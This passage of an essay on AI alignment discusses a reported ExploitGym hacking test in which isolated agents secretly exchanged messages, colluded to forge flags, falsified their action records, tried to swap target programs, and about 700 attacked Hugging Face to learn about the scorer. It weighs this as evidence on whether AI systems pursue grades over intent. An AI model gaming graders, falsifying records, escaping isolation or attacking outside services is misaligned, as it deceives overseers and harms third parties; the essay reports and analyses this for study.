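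A larger case followed in July, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that many worked together on ways to cheat.

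Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject flags obtained the wrong way. So they tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify their records and learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out more about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on this check, so the flags the agents had generated would have been enough.

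This is good evidence for one premise of the pessimistic case, that a system can understand what people meant without pursuing it. The agents knew the attack was outside their task and could describe in detail how a real solution differs from a faked one. The evidence also counts against a hopeful reading of Turner. He is right that rewarding an agent during training does not have to make it want high grades, but some trained agents clearly do pursue them, at great length and in ways nobody planned.

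However, the agents were not simply maximizing their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. The agents' motives remain partly uncertain, because the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to read most of the records, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside the scope of their investigation.

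Even a clear case of exploiting a grader is only indirect evidence about an AI that cares slightly about people. The ExploitGym scorer belonged to someone else, and the agents wanted it to pass them. They used accurate beliefs about computers, and some false ones about the scorer, to try to achieve this. They falsified records to mislead the scorer, but there is no sign that they wanted to mislead themselves into thinking they had passed. Similarly, a person who cheats on an exam may care about friends and family without looking for easy substitutes for them.

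Agents given an impossible task also faced a different choice, because they could pass only by cheating. An AI that liked people would have real people available, and they would score well by its own standard. This difference does not explain METR's results in June, which came from a general set of software tasks.

The evidence would be much more direct if an AI learned its liking for people from a grader. If developers rewarded a model whenever its answers seemed to show concern for human welfare, the model might learn to want answers that seem that way. Its preference would then be about a report, like that of the AI with the card in front of its camera, and the behaviour of the ExploitGym agents would be a fair guide to how it might satisfy it. If the model instead learned to care what happened to people, its skill at deceiving graders would be little evidence of whether it would accept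 a substitute for people.
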